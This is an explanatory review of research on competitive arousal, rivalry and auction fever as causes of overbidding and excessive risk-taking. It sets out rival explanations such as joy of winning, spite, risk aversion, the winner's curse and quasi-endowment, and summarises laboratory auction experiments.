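# Competitive Arousal and Rivalry as Causes of Excessive Risk-Taking

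## Competitive arousal, rivalry and the auctions used to study them

Competitive arousal is bodily excitement caused by competing with others. Some psychologists blame it for bids, deals and gambles that people later regret. Most of the research concerns auctions, where buyers sometimes pay far more than they had planned. The broader question is whether competing against someone can lead people to take risks they would have rejected when calm.

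In this literature, "arousal" refers only to activation of the body by the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart and makes the skin sweat. Researchers can therefore measure it with a heart monitor or electrodes on the skin. Coffee and exercise also produce arousal, but competitive arousal comes from the contest itself, such as from an opponent or a deadline, and supposedly interferes with careful choice. "Auction fever" is the popular name for the emotionally charged bidding that may follow, in which people offer more than they would have chosen to when calm.

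### The competitive arousal model

Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) proposed the standard account in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*. In their account, head-to-head competition, time pressure and an audience all raise arousal, which narrows attention and cuts deliberation short, so people bid more.

Facing one or two opponents is more exciting, and more worrying, than being one bidder among many. A deadline adds to the strain. So does an audience, which for a manager may be the press or a few watching colleagues, according to *When Winning Is Everything*, CBS News' summary of advice that the three scholars wrote for executives in 2008. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000), a research proposal prompted partly by a Chicago charity sale where fibreglass cows sold for several times their estimates, takes its evidence that such conditions raise arousal from outside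 auctions. Athletes' heart rates and reported anxiety rise in competition, and many experiments suggest that merely being watched can raise arousal.

Arousal then changes how people think. They take in less information and rely on simple rules or on whatever worked last time. Ku cites experiments by the psychologist Haim Mano in which more aroused people offered more for lottery tickets and less for insurance, both shifts towards risk. In an auction, the simplest rule is to raise the bid again. Ku expected arousal to make practised bidders do this by strengthening well-learned habits, and novices by stopping them from thinking the situation through. This is a weakness in the argument, because the model predicts more bidding from both groups, so evidence about bidders' experience cannot easily count against it.

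Time pressure may excite a bidder, but it also leaves less time to think, which could change bids without any arousal. Ku planned to separate the two effects with a countdown clock that always ran for five seconds but showed hundredths of a second to some bidders and only whole seconds to others. This would vary the feeling of hurry while keeping the available time the same.

For years, the evidence for the last step, from arousal to higher bids, was only suggestive. In *Auction Fever*, Adam, Ku and Lux (2019) reported what they describe as the first causal evidence. They raised people's arousal outside the auction, for example by playing energetic music or having them write an essay against their own opinion, and found higher bids afterwards. They could not determine how arousal raises bids. It might impair judgment, as the original model proposes, or increase the appetite for risk. Bidders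 might also misread a pounding heart as a sign that they really want the item.

Arousal does not always lead people to take more risk. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not to compete while playing a card game that measures risk-taking. The competitors showed more sympathetic arousal but took no more risk on average. A study that finds only a faster heartbeat during a contest therefore hasn't tested the model's claim that arousal increases risk-taking.

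*The desire to win* (Malhotra, 2010) added a motive to the causal chain, the desire to beat the opponent even when winning is costly and brings no later advantage. This desire was stronger among online bidders when head-to-head competition and time pressure coincided, and in a laboratory study it statistically accounted for the effect of those two conditions on overbidding. On Malhotra's account, bidders who overbid want to win and may be pursuing that goal competently, whereas the original account holds that they still want a good deal and reason badly about how to get one.

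One experiment separates this motive from ordinary calculation. Participants had a preset bidding limit and learned that a competitor had bid $150. Some believed that eight other contenders remained, others that only one did. Scientific American reported that those facing a single opponent felt more excited and anxious and were far more likely to exceed their limit. If anything, a calculating bidder should be more willing to exceed it when eight contenders remain, because their continued interest is a better sign that the item is worth having.

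### Competition and rivalry

In the competitive arousal model, "rivalry" means competing directly against a few opponents, who may be strangers. Other researchers use the word for something more personal.

The psychologist Morton Deutsch defined competition in 1949 as a situation of opposed interests, in which one side succeeds only if the other fails. Two strangers bidding for the same lamp are competing. *The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) defines rivalry as a relationship with a particular competitor that makes the outcome matter more than the material stakes warrant. It opens with the basketball player Magic Johnson, who circled the Boston games on each new season's schedule because Larry Bird played for Boston, even though a win over Boston counted no more in the standings than any other win.

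Rivalry in this sense exists in the competitor's mind, so an observer cannot infer it from market shares or league tables. It can also be one-sided, as a small firm may be obsessed with a large one that hardly notices it. According to *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018), rivalry tends to arise from similarity between the competitors, evenly matched contests and repeated encounters.

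Most laboratory auctions put strangers against each other for an hour, which creates competition and perhaps arousal but leaves little room for a history between the bidders. Even without that history, who bidders think they are facing can affect the outcome. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, found that telling people their opponent was or might be human raised the median price in a bidding contest by 6.7% of the prize, with the actual opponent held fixed. They did not measure arousal.

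### Auction formats and kinds of value

Auctions suit this research because each bid records a decision as a number. An experimenter can fix what the item is worth, record what people planned to pay, and compare both with what they bid. Studies repeatedly use four auction formats. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) describes how a rational bidder would behave in each.

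In an ascending auction, also called an English auction, bidders openly raise the price until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder pays that price. The sensible plan is to keep bidding until the price reaches what the item is worth to you.

A second-price sealed auction leads to the same result in a less familiar way. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is exactly what the item is worth to you, because your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay. If you bid less, you may miss a chance to buy the item for less than it is worth to you, and if you bid more, you may win it at a price above its worth to you.

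In a first-price sealed auction, bids are secret and the highest bidder pays what he or she bid. Bidding the full amount the item is worth to them would leave no profit, so people should bid less, accepting a smaller chance of winning in return for a better price. Governments often award contracts through such auctions.

A Dutch auction starts at a high price and lowers it until someone accepts. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells about 20 million flowers a day this way. In theory, a Dutch auction is the same game as a first-price sealed auction, since in both the bidder picks a single price without knowing what the others will do.

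Ku argued that a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone bids, should excite people more than an ascending auction and so bring in more money, because each bidder has only one chance to act and any competitor could bid first. Standard theory predicts equal average revenue from all four standard auction formats when bidders are indifferent to risk and value the item independently of one another. The evidence available to Ku in 2000 was mixed. Dutch auctions usually brought in less than first-price sealed auctions in the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a falling price makes people bid more, but they brought in about 30% more in a field experiment with collectible cards.

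Auctions also differ in the kind of value the item has. With a private value, what the item is worth to each bidder depends only on that bidder's own tastes or uses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where what other people would pay does not change what the dinner is worth to you. With a common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The usual example is the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area, where each company has its own geological estimate and the winner is often the one whose estimate was most over-optimistic.

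This affects how to interpret a bidder exceeding their own limit. If other companies keep bidding for the oil, their bids are evidence of its value, so raising one's limit may be reasonable. A diner who already knows how much she values what she is bidding on doesn't have that reason to raise hers.

### Three benchmarks for overbidding

Researchers define overbidding as bidding above the item's value, above the limit the bidder set beforehand, or above the bid that theory recommends. The same bid can count as overbidding under one definition but not another.

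Suppose a bidder wants a painting for her own wall and values it at $80. Before the auction she writes down a limit of $65, but she ends up bidding $70.

| Benchmark | Ascending auction | First-price sealed auction, four bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Item's value to her | $80: not overbidding | $80: not overbidding |
| Her earlier limit | $65: overbidding | $65: overbidding |
| Theoretical optimum | Stay in up to $80: not overbidding | $60: overbidding |

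The $60 figure assumes that each of the other three bidders has a private value equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and that all four care only about their average profit. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own bid, each person bids three quarters of their value. A $60 bid wins about 51% of the time and earns her $20 when it does, for an average profit of $10.24. A $70 bid wins about 81% of the time but earns only $10 when it does, so the average falls to $8.13. By this standard she has overbid. She can't lose money, but the mistake costs her about $2 on average.

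In the ascending auction, her $65 limit is what conflicts with theory. In theory, she should keep bidding past $65, because winning at any price below $80 leaves her better off. She may have set the limit too low, or she may have had other uses for the money, in which case $80 was the wrong figure for the painting's value to her.

Economists testing auction theory mostly define overbidding as bidding above the item's value to the bidder or above the theoretically optimal bid, which are the same in a second-price auction with private values. *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026) reports overbidding rates of 17% to 29% in such auctions when entry was expensive. Those bidders were not outbidding each other in front of a crowd, so overbidding by itself is poor evidence of auction fever. Ku instead defined auction fever as exceeding the bidder's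 own limit. This definition comes closer to testing whether people do what they would have rejected when calm, provided they meant the limit seriously and learned nothing new before exceeding it.

### When more risk is excessive

To and colleagues follow the usual definition of risk, in which the riskier of two options with the same average payoff is the one whose outcomes vary more. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is riskier than a sure $50. That doesn't make the coin flip a worse choice, and someone who needs $100 by tonight should probably take it.

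Contests often create needs of that sort. To and colleagues cite research on stock-car racing in which larger gaps between the winners' prizes and everyone else's led drivers to take more risks. If fourth place pays almost nothing, a driver in fourth has good reason to attempt a pass that will probably fail, even if he is calm. Risk is excessive when it goes beyond what best serves the decision-maker's own considered goals, so researchers need to know something about those goals, as well as the behaviour, to show that a risk was excessive.

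Pressure from a rival might make people more cautious. According to the threat rigidity hypothesis, an older idea in management research, people under threat retreat to familiar and conservative strategies, and a rival can threaten one's self-esteem. To and colleagues predicted that rivalry would instead increase risk-taking, partly because of arousal and partly because they expected rivalry to produce a promotion focus, a state of mind directed more at gains and ideals than at avoiding losses.

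Whether a high bid is risky depends on the auction. In the sealed auction for the painting, moving from $60 to $70 was cautious, because the bidder gave up some profit for a better chance of getting any. Bidding high for an oil field of unknown size is risky because the winner can lose money. Raising again in a dollar auction is also risky, because the runner-up has to pay too.

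## Competing explanations for overbidding and added risk

People sometimes bid or gamble too much while calm. A bidder may enjoy winning, want to make a competitor pay more, or misjudge what the item is worth. Someone who is losing a contest may have nothing to gain from playing safe. Most of these explanations predict the same high bids as arousal does, so researchers have to look for situations in which the predictions differ.

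### Joy of winning

Shoppers talk about "winning" a lamp on eBay when they would just say they bought it in a store. Adam (2010), in *Measuring Emotions in Electronic Auctions*, cites a survey in which 76.8% of respondents saw other online bidders as competitors and spoke of winning and losing. If winning is pleasant, people may pay for it as they would for a concert ticket. Economists call this pleasure the joy of winning and model it as a fixed value that a person places on winning itself.

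Some of the better evidence for explanations other than excitement during bidding comes from people's decisions to enter auctions. In the laboratory auctions of *Entry into Auctions*, people joined more often than theory predicted, before any bidding could excite them. In second-price auctions, they also bid above the item's value more than half of the time, and those bids exceeded the value by 27% on average.

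Suppose there are n risk-neutral bidders, who care only about their average gain. Each has a private value v, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and gets an extra benefit w from winning, so winning is worth v + w.

In a second-price auction, the best bid equals what winning is worth to the bidder, so a joy of winning worth w raises it from v, the value of the item, to v + w. In a first-price auction with n bidders, a bidder in equilibrium offers what she expects the strongest rival's value to be if her own is the highest. Without joy of winning, that is v(n − 1)/n. Since w adds the same amount to everybody's value, the bid becomes w + v(n − 1)/n.

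With two bidders and v = 0.60, increasing w from 0 to 0.05 raises the first-price bid from 0.30 to 0.35 and the second-price bid from 0.60 to 0.65.

Suppose the rival in the second-price auction bids 0.62. Our bidder wins, pays 0.62 for something worth 0.60, and loses 0.02 in money. But she also gets 0.05 worth of enjoyment from winning, so she is 0.03 better off than if she had lost the auction, even though an experimenter who records only the money would count her bid as a mistake.

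In the first-price auction, she wins 60% of the time whether or not the bidders enjoy winning, because the enjoyment raises both their bids. Her average monetary profit falls from 0.18 to 0.15, and enjoyment worth 0.03 on average makes up the difference. In effect, the seller collects the value of the enjoyment. Neither bidder has misjudged anything, and both would bid the same way again.

A bidder who knows she likes winning would allow for that when setting her limit. A stable joy of winning can therefore explain why she bids above the item's value, but not why she exceeds a limit she set an hour earlier and meant to keep.

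A fixed joy of winning, w, also fits the pattern of bids poorly. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) point out that it should raise bids by the same amount at every value. With two bidders and w = 0.05, anyone who values the item at less than 0.10 should bid more than that value, even in a first-price auction. Morgan et al. knew of no study that had found this. They also cite two-bidder experiments by Holt and Sherman in which bids started near zero and rose by about 0.67 for each unit of value, whereas a fixed w predicts bids that start above zero and rise by 0.5.

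The joy of winning, w, may depend on the opponent. In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) gave bidders signals about their rivals' values. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought their rivals had similar values, as if beating an equal were worth more. This fits the idea that rivalry arises from similarity and close contests. It also makes joy of winning harder to distinguish from Malhotra's desire to win, especially if w can rise as a deadline approaches. The two explanations still differ on whether the bidder would have endorsed paying for the win beforehand.

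### Spite

A spiteful bidder dislikes seeing a rival make a profit. In Morgan and colleagues' model, the loser's utility falls by α times the winner's profit, where α measures the strength of spite. If α = 1, a dollar of profit for the rival hurts the loser as much as losing a dollar.

With two such bidders in a second-price auction, and values again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is (2v + 1)/3. Someone with a value of 0.60 bids about 0.73. The overbid falls from 0.30 at a value of 0.10 to 0.03 at a value of 0.90. A bidder with a low value overbids more because she will probably lose, and the loser's bid sets the price, so her bid mostly serves to raise what the winner pays.

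Driving up the price a rival pays may be shrewd rather than malicious. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, give the example of a closed market, where a competitor's loss is likely to bring a company future gains. A telecoms company might want a rival to overpay for radio spectrum so that it has less to spend elsewhere. Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, add that a company may escalate to build a reputation that deters later attacks. They also warn that such reasons can be rationalisations after the fact.

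Spite offers another explanation for the experiment in which people exceeded their limits far more often against one remaining opponent than against eight. In an ascending auction, a spiteful bidder should stop at her own value while three or more people remain, because dropping out then does not set the final price, but she should bid beyond it once only two remain. Overbidding between the last two bidders therefore does not require arousal, although the participants in that experiment did report more excitement.

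Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, found a more specific sign of spite. Groups of four students bid for the same item three times, learning more about one another's values each time. Among bidders in the second-price auctions who learned that a rival had a higher value, 14% overbid before learning this and 32% overbid afterward. Many of the overbids were slightly below the rival's value, where they would raise the price the winner paid with little risk that the overbidder would win. Of 40 participants, 24 reported having overbid, and half of those volunteered that they had wanted to reduce the winner's earnings.

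Andreoni and colleagues also argue that joy of winning could account for at most 10% of the overbids, because the other 90% did not exceed the highest rival value the bidder knew. I would not rely on that figure, because a bidder with a small joy of winning adds the same small amount to the bid whether or not it is enough to win.

The increase from 14% to 32% is better evidence, because a fixed joy of winning would produce no change when a bidder learns about her rivals.

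In *Spite vs. risk*, Kirchkamp and Mill (2019) measured spite separately from bidding. One of their measures let people reduce another participant's payoff without gaining anything themselves. Of the 244 participants, 138 then played an auction in which the higher bidder won the prize but both paid the lower bid, much as two sides in a strike both bear the costs until one gives in. More spiteful people overbid more, and more risk-averse people bid less, as theory predicts for this format. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because the best-fitting model required a spite parameter (α) of 0.66, yet only 18% of participants behaved spitefully at all on the payoff-reduction measure, and the three measures of spite barely agreed with one another.

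Another way to test these explanations is to change the auction rules. In *An Externality-Robust Auction*, Bartling and Netzer designed a format in which caring about other bidders' profits should not affect one's bid. On average, people overbid in an ordinary second-price auction but bid their value in the new format. If they had overbid simply because they enjoyed winning, they would probably have overbid in the new format too, since they could still win.

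Spite should also weaken against a computer, which has no profits to resent, but a computer may be a less exciting opponent too. Adam describes an experiment in which people reacted more strongly, as measured physiologically, to unfair offers from a human than from a computer, and rejected the human's unfair offers more often. The higher prices that Ferraz and Houf found when people thought they might be facing a human could therefore reflect spite, arousal or both. Separating the two requires measuring arousal as well as changing the opponent.

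### Risk aversion, regret and miscalculation

Bidding high in a first-price auction can be the cautious choice, as it was for the painting. The $60 bid is the equilibrium if all four bidders care only about average profit. If they are risk-averse instead, doubling a bidder's profit less than doubles their satisfaction. When each bidder's satisfaction grows with the square root of profit, for example, the equilibrium bid for the woman who values the painting at $80 rises to about $69.

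Morgan and colleagues proved that spite and this kind of risk aversion can produce identical bids in first-price auctions. For example, a bidder whose satisfaction grows with the square root of profit bids the same as a spiteful bidder with α = 1, so first-price bids alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Second-price auctions can distinguish them, because bidding one's value is best there whatever one's attitude to risk, so risk aversion can't explain bids above value.

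The first-price auctions run by Andreoni and colleagues support risk aversion over joy of winning as an explanation for overbidding. Bidders who knew only their own value bid about 79% of it, compared with a predicted 75%. When the person with the highest value knew everyone else's, the overbidding nearly disappeared, and the typical bid matched the second-highest value. Knowing the others' values removes most of the risk without reducing the pleasure of winning. However, Kirchkamp and Mill found that neither measured risk aversion nor measured spite explained average overbidding among their 106 first-price bidders.

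If arousal only increased people's appetite for risk, it should lower their bids in a first-price auction for an item whose value they know. Higher bids there would suggest another cause, such as a stronger desire to win.

Fear of regret may also explain overbidding. Someone who loses and then learns that a slightly higher bid would have won at a profit may wish she had offered more. Adam describes an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay in which people bid more when they knew they would learn the winning bid if they lost. Kirchkamp and Mill note that a later study with a large sample failed to replicate this result.

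Second-price bidders may also miscalculate. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, propose that people overestimate how much bidding above their value improves their chance of winning, or underestimate how much it could cost them. The format does little to correct these errors. Someone who values an item at $50 and bids $60 loses money only if the next-highest bid is between $50 and $60. If it is $40, she makes the same profit as if she had bid $50, and may conclude that bidding high works. In an ascending auction she would see the price pass $50, which may be why people overbid much less in that format.

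### The winner's curse

As with drilling rights, the highest bidder for any common-value item is often the one who most overestimated its value. Suppose a jar holds $10 in coins and five people estimate $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14, which average to the correct amount. If each bids $2 below their own estimate, the winner pays $12 and loses $2, a loss called the winner's curse. A calm bidder also suffers it if she forgets that winning suggests her estimate was too high.

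More bidders make the winner's curse worse, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the item's true value. Competitive arousal theory, by contrast, predicts the strongest effect with only one or two opponents. Researchers can remove the curse by telling each bidder what the item is worth to her, and any overbidding that remains needs another explanation.

Migheli (2019) notes in *The Winner's Curse in Auctions with Losses* that bidders may overpay for an item of uncertain value because they have poor information, because they are willing to pay for winning, or both. In his auctions, the second-highest bidder also lost money, and he found a trade-off between the size of the possible loss and how much people would pay to win.

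To separate the effect of arousal from the winner's curse, Adam and colleagues randomly assigned people to high or low arousal before they bid on jars of coins. The high-arousal group matched long strings of symbols under time pressure, with energetic music and prizes for the best performers. The low-arousal group did an easier version to spa music. Everyone then made one secret bid per jar against two other bidders. Both groups faced the same risk of the winner's curse, so it cannot by itself explain why the high-arousal group bid about half a standard deviation more.

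Winning prices were €0.46 higher for a jar worth €2.37 and €0.96 higher for one worth €11.85, though the evidence for this difference was weaker than for the difference in bids. The symbol task was a competition, so it might have left people in a competitive mood. The essay experiment avoids that objection because it involved no contest beforehand.

A fixed joy of winning, a fixed level of spite and the winner's curse do not fully explain these results. Joy of winning and spite may still matter, since arousal could raise bids by making winning feel more important or the rival more irritating.

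### Quasi-endowment

The leader in an online auction may start to feel that she already owns the item, which researchers call quasi-endowment. Being outbid then feels like a loss, and people generally mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Heyman, Orhun and Ariely (2004), in *Auction fever*, found evidence for quasi-endowment in two experiments, one with hypothetical bids and one with real money. As Adam describes the hypothetical version, people imagined leading an auction for either one day or five days before someone outbid them. Those who imagined the longer lead made higher new bids.

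The effect of time helps distinguish the explanations. Few people stay excited for five days, so when a bidder leads for a long time with little competing bidding, arousal should fade while attachment to the item grows.

An experiment by Wolf and colleagues, also described by Adam, is less clear. Participants imagined leading an auction for a music player, then learned either that another bidder had overtaken them or that the seller had cancelled the auction but they could bid on an identical player. Those who had been overtaken bid more, which might show attachment to a particular item. But only they had lost the lead to another bidder, so a desire to beat that bidder would produce the same result.

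The same researchers found cleaner evidence of attachment with coffee mugs. People who had handled a mug for 30 seconds before the auction bid more than those who had handled it for 10, even in sealed auctions, where nobody takes the lead. Attachment can evidently raise bids without a visible contest. Ehrhart and colleagues found that people also bid more when the auctioneer named a current leader, and more still when bidders gained the lead by being quick rather than by chance. Pride in earning the lead could explain that last difference just as well as a feeling of ownership could.

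### Contests that reward gambling

In a winner-take-all contest, the competitor who is behind has the same reason to gamble as the stock-car driver in fourth place. Suppose two gymnasts, Ana and Bea, compete for a single $100 prize. Ana has finished with 10 points. Bea has 8 and one routine left. An easy routine will certainly add 1 point. A hard one has a 30% chance of adding 3 points and otherwise adds none.

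| Bea's choice | Average points gained | Chance of winning | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy routine | 1.0 | 0% | $0 |
| Hard routine | 0.9 | 30% | $30 |

The hard routine is riskier and earns fewer points on average, but it is the only one that can win. If Bea had started the last round with 10 points, with the same opponent, crowd and clock, she should have chosen the easy routine because it would have guaranteed her the prize.

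An experimenter could test this explanation by paying Bea $10 for each point instead of awarding a prize for first place. The easy routine would then earn her $10 and the hard one $9 on average. If she still chose the hard routine, the prize structure could not be the reason.

Even when incentives favor gambling, some gambles are not justified. If failing the hard routine also cost Bea $40 in medical bills, she would still come out $2 ahead on average. If the bills were $50, she would lose $5 on average, and the risk would be excessive unless winning meant something to her beyond the money.

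### Theories that predict caution or mixed effects

Threat rigidity, the retreat to familiar strategies under pressure, starts from much the same narrowing of attention as competitive arousal. Adam and colleagues cite a 1981 paper on threat rigidity by Staw, Sandelands and Dutton as evidence of that narrowing. The two theories differ in the behaviour they predict. The familiar response may be to bid again for a bidder in a fast auction, or to cut costs and stick with the existing product for a manager who is losing customers.

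Neither theory can therefore predict the direction of the effect until someone specifies the familiar response. Research on arousal in general is also inconclusive. Adam and colleagues cite one study linking high arousal to more risk-taking and another linking it to greater loss aversion, which would normally make people avoid gambles that could leave them worse off.

According to the opposing-processes account, people who focus on the chance of doing better than others treat competition as a challenge, while those who focus on the chance of doing worse treat it as a threat to avoid. The account predicts that the first group will take more risks than the second. If half the competitors take two more risks than usual and the other half take two fewer, the average number of risks does not change.

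This would explain why Hangen and colleagues found more arousal among competitors but no more risk-taking on average. People can be highly aroused whether they feel challenged or threatened, so researchers also need to measure separately which one a person feels, preferably before the risky choice. Otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by saying that bold people felt challenged and cautious people felt threatened.

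### Tests that separate the explanations

If arousal caused a high bid, a break before the final decision should lower it. But a break also gives people time to think, so it could correct an ordinary miscalculation too. A better test gives everyone the same length of break, but has some people rest while others do something that keeps their heart rate up.

Regret can also help researchers tell these explanations apart. Someone who paid for the pleasure of winning should still think the price was fair the next day, whereas someone carried away by arousal may not. A victim of the winner's curse will also regret the purchase, but only after learning what the item was worth, so researchers should ask about regret before then.

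| Test | If arousal is the cause | If something else is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arousal before the auction and measure it | Bids rise with arousal | Fixed joy of winning, fixed spite and the winner's curse predict no change |
| Replace a human opponent with a computer that bids identically | The effect shrinks only if arousal falls | Spite weakens even if arousal stays the same |
| Tell a second-price bidder that a rival has a higher value | No change unless the news is exciting | Spite pushes bids up to just below the rival's value |
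| Tell bidders exactly what the item is worth to them | Overbidding continues | The winner's curse disappears |
| Vary how long a bidder leads before losing the lead | The effect fades during a long, quiet lead | Quasi-endowment grows with time in the lead |
| Pay contestants for each point instead of only for first place | Extra gambling continues if arousal stays high | Gambling by those behind stops if the prize was the reason |
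| Have bidders rest before a final decision | Bids fall as arousal falls | Joy of winning and spite persist |
| Ask about regret before revealing new information | Bidders wish they had stopped earlier | Bidders who knowingly paid to win, or to hurt a rival, stand by their bids |

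## Laboratory auctions with rivals, deadlines and audiences

Laboratory experimenters can give some bidders a fast clock and others a slow one, or replace human opponents with computers, while keeping everything else the same. Adam, Krämer and Müller did both in 2015 while recording bidders' heart rates. A faster clock raised bids only when the opponents were people.

### Fast clocks and human opponents

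The three researchers recruited 240 students in Karlsruhe, Germany, about three quarters of them men, and gave each €15 to start with. Three bidders competed in each auction. The price started at €5 and rose in steps of €0.20 until two had dropped out, and the third bought the item. Its resale value was equally likely to be anything from €9.20 to €19.00, with an average of €14.10. Bidders knew this range, but the computer drew the actual value only after the auction.

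Nobody had a private estimate of the item's value, so the winner's curse could not arise, and a rival who kept bidding revealed nothing about the item. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* points out that competitors' bids can be informative in many real auctions.

For half of the bidders, the price rose every five seconds and took almost four minutes to reach €14.10. For the others, it rose every half second and took about 23 seconds. Some bidders faced two other students. The rest knew they faced two computers, which repeated bids students had made in earlier sessions.

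| Opponents and clock | Average price at which bidders dropped out | Average winning price |
|---|---|---|
| People, slow clock | €12.90 | €13.70 |
| People, fast clock | €13.82 | €14.11 |
| Computers, slow clock | €13.22 | €13.63 |
| Computers, fast clock | €12.98 | €13.74 |

The fast clock raised the average dropout price by €0.92 when bidders faced people. Part of that difference may be because some bidders in the slow auctions dropped out unusually early in the last few rounds. But bidders with a fast clock and human opponents also stayed in to higher prices than either group that faced computers.

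Slow reactions can't explain the result, because bidders would also click too late against a computer. A fixed level of spite doesn't explain it either, because it should raise bids against humans at any clock speed. With the slow clock, bidders instead dropped out slightly earlier against humans than against computers.

Whether the students overbid depends on the benchmark. With a fast clock and human opponents, winners paid an average of €14.11 for something worth €14.10 on average, which is about where a bidder who cares only about average profit should stop. The other groups stopped roughly €0.40 lower, and so earned a little for taking the risk. Most participants were risk-averse on a separate test, so they would normally want some reward of that kind. By that standard, the risk was mildly excessive.

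The researchers averaged each bidder's heart rate over the last 15 seconds before they dropped out and compared it with their resting rate. The average was 3.4% above resting with the fast clock and 1.4% below with the slow one. For someone with a resting rate of 75 beats a minute, the difference is less than four beats a minute. Human opponents added between one and two beats.

These differences in heart rate statistically accounted for about 16% of the clock's effect on bids against people, or roughly €0.15. Against computers, the fast clock also raised heart rates but not bids. Adam, Krämer and Müller conclude that arousal affects bidding only when it has a focus, which the prospect of beating other people provides.

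The changes over time fit the arousal account less well. Bidders' heart rates fell over the 15 auctions, while prices in the fast auctions between people kept rising. If arousal were the main reason for high bids, prices should have fallen too, although sitting still also lowers heart rate.

In a follow-up with 216 students, everyone faced human opponents. Some knew only that two other people were bidding, while others also saw their opponents' nicknames and avatars. The price rose by €1 at a time, either every 5 seconds or after at least 25 seconds. Bidders had to click to stay in, so nobody could stay in by failing to react. Winning prices were €0.26 higher with the faster clock and €0.15 higher with nicknames and avatars, for items worth €26.50 on average.

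This time the students rated their own arousal on an 11-point scale. The faster clock raised the average rating from 4.8 to 7.1. It also made them 6.5 percentage points more likely to bid above the item's average value, and reported arousal accounted for about four fifths of that increase.

That share is far larger than the 16% for heart rate, but the scale measured more than physical arousal. Two of its three questions asked whether bidding against the others had been fun and whether the person had felt competitive, so a high score could mean that someone enjoyed the contest.

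### Why human opponents matter

*Bidding Frenzy* (Häubl, Popkowski Leszczyc and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which people were willing to pay more when competitors outbid them more quickly.

In the experiment reported in *Intensity of bidding drives desire to win and willingness to pay* (Brown, 2018), researchers invited people to a supposedly live, campus-wide online auction, but the competitors were a program that countered bids at different speeds. Time pressure alone did not produce the effect described in the title. Being outbid quickly did not change people's estimates of the product's shop price, so they weren't simply taking a fast counterbid as a sign of quality.

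The effect vanished when people knew that a software agent set the speed of the replies. Popkowski Leszczyc compared this to eBay, where a bidder can enter a maximum and let the site raise the bid automatically. When software replies instantly, the speed doesn't suggest that the rival badly wants to win, as it would if a person had replied.

Häubl and colleagues trace the effect to the desire to win, which grows when a fast reply makes the auction feel more competitive. This agrees with Malhotra's account but not with the follow-up in Karlsruhe. There, students who reported a stronger desire to win did bid more, but neither the faster clock nor the avatars strengthened that desire. Perhaps it takes a determined opponent, rather than a countdown, to provoke it.

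Häubl and colleagues also found the same effect with one competitor as with many. The competitive arousal model predicts more excitement with fewer opponents, so this result is evidence against the model, or at least against applying it to every kind of competitive pressure.

Wouter van den Bos and colleagues had found a similar difference between human and computer opponents in 2008, using first-price sealed-bid auctions for items of common value. Overbidding virtually disappeared when the opponents were computers. The winner's curse can arise against either kind of opponent, so it can't fully explain the overbidding unless people assumed that the computers would bid differently.

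Their later study, *Pyrrhic victories* (2013), reports that people bid more when the experiment invoked the rivalry between Stanford and Berkeley, two Californian universities. The evidence is thin because the study had only 40 participants and its reported p-value of under .03 comes from a test that counts differences in only one direction. A test that counts both directions would give about .07, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Both groups also learned to bid closer to the optimum over time.

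Brain imaging has pointed to another motive, the fear of losing. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* describes an experiment by Delgado and colleagues (2008) in which people either bid against another person in an auction or played a lottery against a computer. In both games they had to choose a higher number than their opponent. They could win money, or points towards a ranking of all the participants.

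Activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, was lower after people lost the auction than after they lost the lottery. Delgado and colleagues suggested that people may bid too much because they fear losing to someone. But the opponent was not the only difference between the games, since one was called an auction and the other a lottery. The scanner also recorded reactions to the result, after the bidding was over, so any fear people felt while choosing a number was inferred.

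The Karlsruhe students' results gave little support to this idea. Their reported fear of losing did not predict their bids, and in the experiment with heart monitors their skin conductance reacted more strongly to winning than to losing. The auction format may explain the difference. A bidder who drops out of an ascending auction has already accepted defeat, so losing is no surprise, whereas winning depends on when the last rival gives up.

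Opponents seem to matter even when the best bid does not depend on them. In *A comparison of reward processing during Becker–DeGroot–Marschak and Vickrey auctions*, Newton‐Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) had 28 people bid for household products both in a second-price auction against a person and in a version where a random number replaced the opponent's bid. The best bid is the same in both, but the researchers note that experiments have repeatedly found differences in behaviour. Similarly, in bargaining, Adam, Teubner and Gimpel found a link between arousal and accepting an offer only when the other party was human.

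### When excitement lowers the price

Staying in was the risky choice in the Karlsruhe auctions, but in a Dutch auction the risk is in waiting for the price to fall, because a competitor may take the item first. If arousal makes people more willing to take risks, they should wait longer in Dutch auctions and pay less. If it mainly makes them want to win, they should accept sooner and pay more, as Ku expected.

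An earlier experiment by Adam and two colleagues, which simulated a flower auction with more than 90 participants, supports the first prediction. When the price fell quickly, participants were more excited and final prices were lower (Medical Xpress, 2013).

This need not involve bad judgment. According to Adam, the usual explanation is that people enjoy the suspense of waiting, and enjoy it more when the price is falling fast. They would then be accepting a greater chance of losing the item in exchange for the suspense, much as others may pay for the joy of winning. His thesis reports physiological evidence for such enjoyment, and a brief drop in the winner's heart rate about two seconds before the bid.

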